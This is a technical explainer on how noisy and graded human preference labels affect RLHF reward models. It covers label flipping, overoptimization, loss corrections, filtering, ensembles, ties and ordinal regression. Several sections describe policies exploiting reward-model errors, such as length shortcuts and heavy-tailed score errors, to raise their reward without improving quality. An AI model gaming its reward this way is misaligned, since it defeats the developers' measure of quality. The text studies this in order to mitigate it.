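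Label errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes fall mostly on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm, whereas uniform flipping affects obvious comparisons as often as close ones. Because the Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the first kind of error, a reward model with enough labels can still learn the true reward differences from the share of labels favoring each response. Having a third of labels wrong in this way is therefore much less damaging than having a third flipped uniformly.

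### Policies trained on noisy reward models

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using one reward model trained on clean labels and another trained on labels with 30% flipped. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the policies' answers during training, in place of a human expert. The scores kept rising with clean labels but fell late in training with flipped labels.

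The final policies won 74.3% and 48.7% of their comparisons. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two policies were not compared with each other. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with the target answers from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. If the same comparison was used here, the policy trained on noisy labels, which won 48.7%, gave answers no better than those targets.

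The policy trained with the noisy reward model also moved further from the reference model. Smaller gaps between scores would, on their own, have kept it closer, because they reduce the reward it gains by moving. The noisy reward model must therefore have given some answers misleadingly high scores, or the training procedure must have rescaled its rewards. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the late fall in the expert's grade fits the first.

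In earlier work, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that adding 10 percentage points of noise could lower a policy's win rate by 30 points.

DPO's performance dropped less in Zhang's experiments. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. The lower noise rate may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and reinforces whichever score highest.

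### Why more optimization makes the error worse

A fitted reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If a few flipped labels make it overrate a poem by 2 points, it will do so at every step of reinforcement learning. Writing the poem again doesn't average out the error, whereas collecting more human labels would. Because the reward doesn't distinguish overrated poems from good ones, the policy learns to write both.

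Best-of-N shows the effect without any training. The reference model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By symmetry, an answer with score s has an expected quality of s/2 and an expected error of s/2. With N = 100, the winner scores 3.55 on average, of which 1.77 is quality. A perfect reward model would pick an answer with an average quality of 2.51.

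This reward model still ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Suppose its error comes entirely from having too few labels, and that 30% of those labels were flipped. The same number of clean labels would reduce the variance of the error from 1 to 0.16. The two reward models then compare as follows:

| | Clean labels | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs ranked correctly | 88% | 75% |
| Quality of the best of 100 | 2.33 | 1.77 |
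| Error in its score | 0.37 | 1.77 |

The noisy model keeps 85% of the clean model's accuracy, well within the range that Shen and colleagues measured, but the error in the winning score is almost five times as large. This is because selection favors the top-scoring answers, which are overrated much more often than answers in the ordinary pairs used to test accuracy.

In this normal case, the winner's quality keeps rising as N grows, but more slowly than its score. The late decline in Zhang's experiment requires worse errors, such as ones that are occasionally enormous. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². As N grows, the winner's score then comes almost entirely from its error, and its quality falls back to the reference model's average.

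Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty doesn't prevent this when errors have such heavy tails. With the tail just described, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy could give those answers 1% of its probability and otherwise copy the reference model. Its average score would rise by about 20, while its KL divergence would be at most 0.14. If error and quality are independent, its answers would be no better on average. By favoring answers even further into the tail, the policy could raise its score without limit at an ever smaller KL divergence. With normally distributed errors, the same 1% shift would raise the score by only about 0.05. Kwa's team tested actual reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, so they present the heavy-tailed case mainly as a risk for future sources of reward.

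Errors can also harm a policy because they are easy to find. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trace overoptimization to a combination of noisy labels and the tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length or a style of phrasing. Unlike an error confined to one odd poem, an error tied to length raises the score of every long answer, so a policy can exploit it with a small change in behaviour.

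### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of quality directly. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and optimized against the proxies. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward under best-of-N follows

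gold reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The reward rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. For reinforcement learning, the term bd becomes b log d. The law shows how far to optimize against a given reward model, but only once someone has measured a and b.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the best amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons M. In their model, the gain in true quality from any policy with a KL divergence of at most K satisfies

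gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and q is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit, K, reflects how far the policy may move. The second reflects how much the comparisons can reveal, since nobody can reliably pick out an excellent answer that the data say nothing about. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can only exploit the proxy's errors.

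Under this law, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. If every answer suited every prompt, the ceiling at 300,000 comparisons would be only 1.37 times its level at 600. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3, which for best-of-N means drawing ten times as many candidates.

The ceiling is the same for noisy Bradley-Terry labels. Noise lowers the gain that the researchers can guarantee but doesn't change the form of the gain's growth. Their experimental results support this. They drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the best gold reward that each proxy reached. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For a proxy with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%.

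Noise could lower the whole curve without changing its shape, so a good fit to the shape doesn't mean the noise was harmless. With noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. The team suspect real data need more comparisons before the noise averages out. They tested only selecting and reweighting existing answers, and left human labels and policy training to later work.

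For all four prompts they examined closely, the gold scores had a shorter tail at the top than at the bottom, unlike the symmetric normal distribution in the example above. When few answers are much better than average, selection has less true quality to find, so error may make up more than half of a very high score.

### How much noise real datasets contain

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 1% to almost 50%. Zhang and colleagues reprint rates from Gao, Alon and Metzler. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

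| Dataset | Gao, Alon and Metzler | Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 35.5–41.9% | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | – | 39.0% |
| WebGPT | 34.8% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 22.0–36.0% | – |
| MT-Bench | 15.0–37.0% | – |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 21.3–27.0% | – |
| UltraFeedback | – | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | – | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | – | 1.4% |

Some of these rates may measure disagreement between raters rather than error. The upper figure for summaries, 27%, is 100% minus the 73% agreement among Stiennon's researchers. If two raters each err independently at rate e, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement of 27% then implies an error rate of 16%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. That implies an error rate of 24% if both groups erred equally often, or 37% for the crowdworkers if the researchers never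 erred. Any disagreement due to taste would lower these estimates.

Cleanlab has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what a classifier can predict. Pan's team define the problem for single answers, and their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is twice its number of pairs. This suggests that they labelled each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled even though the rater made no mistake, which would inflate the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP.

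Low estimates deserve similar caution, because they show only that labels follow a pattern, which may be the wrong one. If raters consistently prefer long answers, a classifier learns to predict that preference and doesn't flag the labels that follow it. Only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels looked suspicious, but crowdworkers in the related *Safe RLHF* project agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

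Reading a suspicious pair sometimes, but not always, shows whether its label is an error. Zhang's team give examples from HH-RLHF that a reward model kept failing to learn. In one, a new cat owner asks what a pet needs, and the label ranks "What do you want to know?" above an answer with useful advice, which looks like an error. In another, the label ranks advice on hiding evidence above a refusal. The rater may have clicked the wrong answer, or may have deliberately rewarded the more helpful one. The team also found pairs in which people struggled to tell the two answers apart.

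### Changing the loss

Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong. For an assumed error rate ε and a reward gap Δ in favour of the recorded winner, the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

With smoothing, a single label can no longer push the reward gap toward infinity, because the loss is lowest at a finite gap (0.85 when ε = 0.3). Smoothing doesn't correct the flipped labels, and it shrinks gaps a second time, since the smoothed loss equals the average loss after flipping another share ε of the labels. If 30% of labels are already wrong, smoothing with ε = 0.3 has the same average effect as a total error rate of 42%. Smoothing helps because the reward model memorizes fewer individual mistakes.

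A corrected loss aims to recover the original gaps. When both error rates equal e, the version in *CleanRM* becomes

[−(1 − e) log σ(Δ) + e log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The correction assumes that the engineer knows e and, in this form, that e is the same for every pair. At e = 0.3, it multiplies the loss for the recorded winner by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. At e = 0.4, the weights are 3 and 2, so each wrong label has a larger effect on training. On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap grows. The correction therefore removes the average distortion but makes the reward model more sensitive to individual labels.

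Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training and with their own filtering method. The table gives accuracy averaged over five tests.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Two-model filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Changing the loss gained about 2 points when 20% of labels were flipped and nothing when 40% were. At 40%, each label carries only 1/25 as much information about a weak preference as a clean label would, and no loss function can recover the lost information.

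### Filtering suspicious pairs

Filtering removes pairs that probably have the wrong label. In the second part of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and used their votes to judge each label. The method assumes that the models learn the real pattern and make different mistakes, so a label that disagrees with most of their predictions is probably wrong.

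Zhang's team uses two reward models. In each batch of training data, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them, so neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. With 40% of HH-RLHF's labels flipped, the selected model scored 74.4% on RewardBench, against 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own data and 64.4% without filtering. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels. The engineer needs a rough idea of the noise rate to decide how many pairs to discard.

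SelectiveRM, the method in Pan's optimal-transport paper, compares each label with the labels of similar answers and discards those that fit worst. It relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF with artificial noise, it raised the share of variation that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. Policies trained with the resulting rewards improved less. The safety score of Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan's team acknowledge that the method may fail under systematic bias, when errors form a consistent pattern.

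Filtering can also remove the disagreement a reward model needs to learn how large a reward gap should be. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer poem A, and the filter discards 30 of the 45 labels for poem B because they contradict the majority. A's share rises to 55 out of 70, or 79%, and the fitted gap grows from 0.20 to 1.30. Accuracy may not change, but at β = 0.1 the policy would almost never write B.

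### Checking a small clean set

Engineers can measure label noise against a small set of carefully checked labels. *CleanRM* uses 5% of the training data for this purpose. It trains a second network to estimate separate error rates for each answer, choosing rates that make the corrected labels resemble the checked ones on similar answers. It then applies the corrected loss. The method assumes that the checked labels are right, that they cover the same kinds of answers as the noisy data, and that the estimated rates are accurate. It works with judgments of single answers, such as likes, and leaves pairwise comparisons to later work.

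Estimating a separate error rate for each answer greatly improved the reward model on HelpSteer, where the artificial noise varied from answer to answer. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187, correcting for one overall error rate raised it to 0.100, and using a rate for each answer raised it to 0.343. Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on rewards from PKU-SafeRLHF, had a HarmBench safety score of 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with ordinary reward-model training.

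These results depend on having a true label for every answer, which the researchers had because they added the noise themselves. Real raters, however, may disagree for good reasons. The paper's example of noisy feedback contrasts a practical reply with an empathetic one and treats raters who prefer empathy as possibly wrong. If experts who favour practical advice provide the clean set, the method will shift everyone else's labels toward the experts' taste.

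### Combining several reward models

Reward-model ensembles make the policy's training more cautious without changing the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with 25% label noise. They trained several proxies and gave each answer a conservative combined score, such as the lowest score from any proxy, so that an answer gained nothing if only one proxy overrated it. This nearly eliminated overoptimization under best-of-N and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, it prevented overoptimization when they added a small KL penalty.

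The benefit of an ensemble depends on the proxies making different errors. Random flips produce many such errors, because small differences in training determine which wrong labels each network memorizes. Ensembles help less when the proxies learn the same mistake from the labels, such as a preference for long answers. They also cost more, as Duan and colleagues point out, because engineers have to train and run several large models.

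## Graded labels and ties in place of a forced choice

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples of summary pairs from the data of Stiennon's team. In one, 22 people compared two summaries of a Reddit post about planning a road trip and split 11 to 11. In the other, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. If only one person had voted on each pair, both pairs would have entered training in the same form, with one summary marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

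A forced choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one, and a rater who sees no difference still has to pick a winner. (A thumbs-up button collects even less information, since the user judges one answer without comparing it to another.) Some developers therefore ask raters how strong their preference is, or let them call a tie. These labels improved reward models in several experiments, but the gains were often small and depend on how each rater interprets options like "slightly better".

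### How other pairs reveal the size of a gap

With one binary label per pair, the reward model infers the size of the reward gap between two responses from other pairs. If poems like A beat middling poems in 73% of comparisons, and middling poems beat weak ones just as often, the model scores A 2 points above a weak poem, even if nobody compared the two.

A reward gap inferred from binary choices measures how reliably people choose an answer, which can differ from how much better they think it is. Suppose one poem has a spelling mistake in its title and another breaks off in its second line, and each loses to a clean poem 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss puts both 2.94 points below the clean poem because they lose equally often, though most raters would probably call the spelling mistake minor. More binary labels on the same two pairs wouldn't show this, but a scale from "slightly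 better" to "much better" would.

### Llama 2's margin loss

For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) reports about 1.4 million such comparisons. To use the grades, Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the usual loss:

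loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as margins that Meta tried for the four preference levels. At a reward gap of 3, the ordinary loss has a slope of only about 0.05. A margin of 3 raises the slope at that point to 0.5, which is the slope of the ordinary loss at a gap of 0. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on a "significantly better" pair long after it would have nearly stopped without the margin.

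Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and tested how often each gave the higher score to the answer the rater had chosen:

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Accuracy in the weakest category is close to chance, but many of the raters' choices there were probably close to guesses too. The overall safety accuracy of 64.5% is possible only if more than half of the test pairs fell into the two weakest categories. A reward model can therefore have an overall accuracy in the sixties and still rarely misjudge an obvious case.

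Meta found that the margin could improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. The model already ranked these pairs most accurately, though Meta also considered them the most important for improving the chat model.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with scale. One plausible explanation is that a large enough dataset contains many similar pairs, whose conflicting labels already show which reward gaps should be small.

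Raters for Llama 3 still marked four levels of preference. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the grades as a filter, training only on pairs in the top two levels and discarding the rest as too similar. With only two levels left, a margin would also have had fewer grades to distinguish. After grading a pair, some raters edited the winning answer to improve it further, which gave Meta three ranked answers instead of two.

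Discarding close calls removes many labels that are little better than random, but it also removes the evidence that some differences are small. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment suggests another drawback. They trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, one had a balanced spread of agreement levels, and one was random. The model trained on the low-agreement set learned slowest, but the model trained on the balanced set did better on held-out comparisons than the one trained on the high-agreement set.

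The reward models also learned different qualities depending on their training set. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Scores from the model trained on high-agreement pairs correlated strongly with ratings of factual consistency (0.75) but only weakly with ratings of coherence (0.35). For the model trained on the balanced set, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Near-unanimous pairs may mostly differ in obvious ways, such as a wrong fact, so a reward model trained only on them would get few examples of subtler differences. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition used only one small dataset.

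### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Projects that collect different kinds of labels usually also use different prompts and answers, which makes the labels hard to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and preferences on the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better of two answers and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, which gave six options. A seventh option was for pairs in which neither answer was valid.

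The team left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Their data give this decision some support, because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. But ties reappeared when the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, for example when two annotators slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second. The team discarded these pairs, along with the 10% where even the three most similar judgments were far apart, and kept 7,118.

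Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in several ways, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. A regression model learned to predict the helpfulness ratings by minimizing the squared error. Other models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the margin loss, or a new scaled loss:

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels.

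The three losses respond differently when raters disagree. Suppose 55% of raters prefer poem A and 45% prefer poem B, and m is 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one. Minimizing the average loss gives these reward gaps, where a negative number means that B scores higher:

| How strongly raters feel | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
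| Everyone strongly | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| A's supporters strongly, B's slightly | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| A's supporters slightly, B's strongly | 0.20 | −0.21 | −0.90 |

When everyone feels strongly, the margin makes the gap almost eight times as large, even though the raters are just as divided. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to write either poem, the optimal policy would almost never write the poem that 45% of people strongly prefer. The scaled loss doesn't widen the gap in this case, but it lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones. This is reasonable only if one person's "much better" means about the same as another's. Such conflicts were rare in Wang's training data because the team had averaged the judgments and removed the disputed pairs.

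The reward models scored as follows on RewardBench:

| Training | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the language model differed by only 0.3 points. The team concluded that the label format matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preference. The scaled loss improved on the ordinary loss by 1.2 points, while the margin gave no improvement when training started from the language model. The best results came from training on the ratings first and then the comparisons, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks.

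The advantage disappeared when the researchers used DPO to train policies directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a test judged by a language model, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, give or take about 3 points. These differences are too small to be evidence for using preference strength, although Wang's team cite the scaled version's results as such. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with their best reward model scored 85.0, so the training method mattered far more than how the grades were used.

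### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 adds a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + λ exp(r(B))]

P(tie) = 1 − P(A over B) − P(B over A)

The number λ, which is at least 1, sets how common ties are. At λ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. At λ = 2, two equally good answers tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time. If A is 2 points better, it wins 79% of the time, ties 15% and loses 6%.

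Suppose 40% of raters prefer poem A, 20% prefer poem B and 40% call a tie. Discarding the ties leaves A with two-thirds of the votes and a gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a vote for each poem, as Christiano's team did in 2017, gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41. The Rao-Kupper model, with λ fitted to the same votes, gives 0.49. Discarding ties therefore exaggerates the preference. If the undecided raters had to choose and guessed, the gap would also be 0.41 on average, but their guesses would add random error that recording ties avoids.

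*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues against using this model for RLHF because λ is one more setting to tune, the formula covers only three levels, and a reward model, unlike a football forecaster, doesn't need to predict ties. The first two objections are much weaker if the cut-off points between levels can be learned during training. The third is correct about prediction, but a reward model still needs reasonable gaps between its scores, and the treatment of ties affects those gaps.

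### Labels as fractions

Liu's team instead turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use it in the familiar loss, where Δ is the reward gap in favour of A:

loss = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

A clear win for A is labeled 1, a tie 0.5 and a clear loss 0, with intermediate grades in between. If the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A, the training loss has the same minimum as with binary labels.

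Fractional labels can have the same average as binary labels but vary much less. Suppose 55% of people prefer poem A. If raters answered "same" (0.5) nine times in ten and "A is better" (1) once in ten, the average would still be 0.55, but 36 labels would distinguish it from a tie as well as 400 binary ones. If raters had five levels, set at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, 20 labels could be enough.

These numbers are a best case because they assume that each rater's answer reflects how divided the whole population is. If 55% of people love rhyme and 45% detest it, honest raters will use only the two ends of the scale, and a finer scale won't reduce the number of labels needed.

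Liu and colleagues tested the method with simulated labels. A strong reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the probability that one answer would beat the other, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five levels from that probability. They also trained on the exact probability. Accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over repeated runs, was:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
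|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. For each model, all the methods scored within about half a point of each other on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The researchers drew the labels from a known probability, so the averages were correct by construction. The experiment therefore shows what graded labels can achieve when raters use the scale exactly as intended.

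### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Margins, weights and fractions all require an engineer to decide how much more "much better" means than "slightly better". Afsharrad's team estimate this from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In this model, a rater's impression equals the reward gap plus a random error, and the rater reports the band in which the impression falls. If a grade covers the band from a lower threshold a to an upper threshold b, its probability is

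P(grade) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

Suppose the grade "better" applies when the reward gap plus logistic noise falls between 1.5 and 3. At a reward gap of 2, the probability of that grade is σ(1) − σ(−0.5), or 35%. The probability of a higher grade is 27%, and of a lower one 38%. The Rao-Kupper model is the special case with two thresholds, −log λ and log λ, where values between them are ties.

The thresholds also limit how much one label can widen the reward gap. With a forced choice, a larger gap always lowers the loss on a single label. With fixed thresholds, the loss on a single "better" label is lowest at a gap of 2.25, the middle of its band. Only the highest and lowest grades have no such limit. The researchers also penalize large thresholds during training, because otherwise the model could keep lowering its loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together.

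Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with the margin loss, the scaled loss and fractional labels. They used two datasets, three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons. The version of their method with the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average score in 7 of them. On RewardBench with HelpSteer2 data and Llama, it had the top score, 84.3% against 80.2% for the margin loss. With Zephyr, it scored 76.8%, lower than the 80.7% for fractional labels. The team ran each setting with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

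Learned thresholds had a clearer advantage in predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, the reward model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. A margin model with thresholds fitted after training did so 16.1% and 48.7% of the time.

The researchers also report that the ordinal model made smaller errors. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong answer scored 0.50 points higher on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of this reduction may reflect a narrower range of scores, since the penalty on thresholds also limits the rewards. A smaller KL coefficient would then cancel that part of the benefit. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, also fell from 433 to 282.

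### Tests with corrupted grades

Afsharrad's team then corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two tests. In one, they moved a share of the grades up or down one level at random. In the other, they replaced a share with grades drawn at random from all seven levels. The last column gives the expected share of clear preferences that the random replacement reverses.

| Grades corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, replaced at random | Preferences reversed by replacement |
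|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

With 25% of grades replaced at random, the score on RM-Bench was 65.5%, compared with 65.4% for the clean baseline, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost 4 points. The paper describes this performance as matching the clean baseline, which is true only on RM-Bench. The 25% rate also overstates the damage to the labels, because many random grades still favour the right answer.

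Moving grades by one level did little harm, even when every grade was moved. This kind of error can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. The score was higher with all the grades moved than with a quarter of them moved, which suggests that scores can vary by a few points from run to run. Many of the differences between methods in the main comparison are no larger than this variation.

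### When raters use the scale differently

The main objection to graded labels is that people use scales differently. One rater may call any noticeable improvement "much better", while another may reserve the phrase for a correct answer compared with a dangerous one. Finer labels then reflect differences between raters as well as between answers.

The HelpSteer2 annotators found it hard to agree on the strength of a preference. Their raw judgments scored 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, where 1 means perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three closest judgments and removed disputed or evenly balanced pairs. Selecting judgments because they agree is bound to raise agreement, so the raw score is the better guide to how people use the scale.

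The test with shifted grades doesn't settle the objection. It was presented as a model of annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but it moved each grade up or down at random, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Consistent errors don't. If a rater who overstates preferences labels most of the poems and one who understates them labels most of the recipes, the reward model will learn larger gaps between poems than between recipes even if the real differences are equal. Reinforcement learning will then change the policy's poems more. A single set of thresholds can't correct this, but separate thresholds for each rater could if each rater labels enough pairs and different raters label similar ones.

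Liu's team compare their assumption that labels are unbiased to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But all of those people judged the same ox, while most preference pairs get one label, and averaging would not remove a shared habit of exaggerating. As a remedy, the team suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This gives annotators the same scale, but it asks them to predict other people's opinions as well as report their own.

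The risk comes mostly from how training uses the grades. A rater who hesitates between "better" and "slightly better" still picks the same winner, so the choice of grade doesn't affect the ordinary loss. It changes the margin loss somewhat, and under the scaled loss it doubles or halves the label's weight. Developers can merge levels later, as Meta did for Llama 3, but they can't recover grades they didn't collect. The extra question does take annotators' time.

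In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale instead of a single score. An ambiguous answer could have a wide spread, and a divisive one could have one peak at a low rating and another at a high rating. The training data can still be forced choices, however. When a pair has one label, the loss pushes the winner toward the top rating and the loser toward the bottom, so the model can learn that two answers are nearly equal in quality only from conflicting labels on similar pairs.

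### Indifference as a target

A tie label trains the reward model to give two answers equal scores. Liu's team trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. The Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench was 83.2% without ties, 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied and 82.4% with three-quarters tied. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 49.3%, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score. The Llama model's accuracy also changed little until all the pairs were ties.

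Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the reward gaps. The researchers measured the average loss on held-out pairs against the strong reward model's probabilities. Gemma's loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were tied. On a pair that divides people evenly, a loss of 6.48 requires a reward gap of about 13. The model had already learned which answer was better from the clear preferences, and adding ties helped it learn when the difference was small.

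When a reward model scores two kinds of answer equally, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. Suppose raters like rhymed and unrhymed poems equally, but 90% of the reference model's poems rhyme. For the optimal policy to write both kinds equally often at a KL coefficient of 0.1, the reward model would have to score unrhymed poems 0.22 points higher.

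One proposal, called calibrating indifference, is to train the model directly to give each of two answers half the time wherever people can't tell them apart. Some training tasks would have a known correct distribution, such as choosing a whole number from 0 to 99 or putting a list of words in random order. The reward would depend on many answers together, since no single number is more random than another. The aim is to remove arbitrary habits that raters never noticed or objected to, and that the model picked up because they happened to occur in preferred answers.

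The proposal includes no experiment, and it is unclear whether a model that chooses evenly among numbers would also choose evenly among styles or subjects. An even split also depends on how the options are counted. If raters like three rhymed poems and one unrhymed poem equally, a model that gives each poem the same probability will rhyme 75% of the time, while one that gives each style the same probability will rhyme 50% of the time. Choosing a number from 0 to 99 avoids this problem because the task specifies the options, which a request for a poem doesn't do.

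## Reward scores that barely differ

Equal scores are appropriate when raters see no difference between two answers. When one answer is clearly better but scores only slightly higher, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal a problem. But reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference. Some algorithms learn very slowly from scores that are close together. GRPO instead rescales every group of scores to the same spread, so it learns quickly from small differences, including those that are only errors.

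### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how far apart the scores lie with a quantity called reward variance. For a prompt x, it is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score r̄(x), taken over the answers the policy writes:

reward variance = average of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)]²

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared reward gap between two random answers from the policy. If the policy writes poem A with probability q and poem B otherwise, and the reward gap is Δ, the variance is q(1 − q)Δ². At q = 0.5, a gap of 2.20 gives a variance of 1.21, and a gap of 0.20 gives 0.01.

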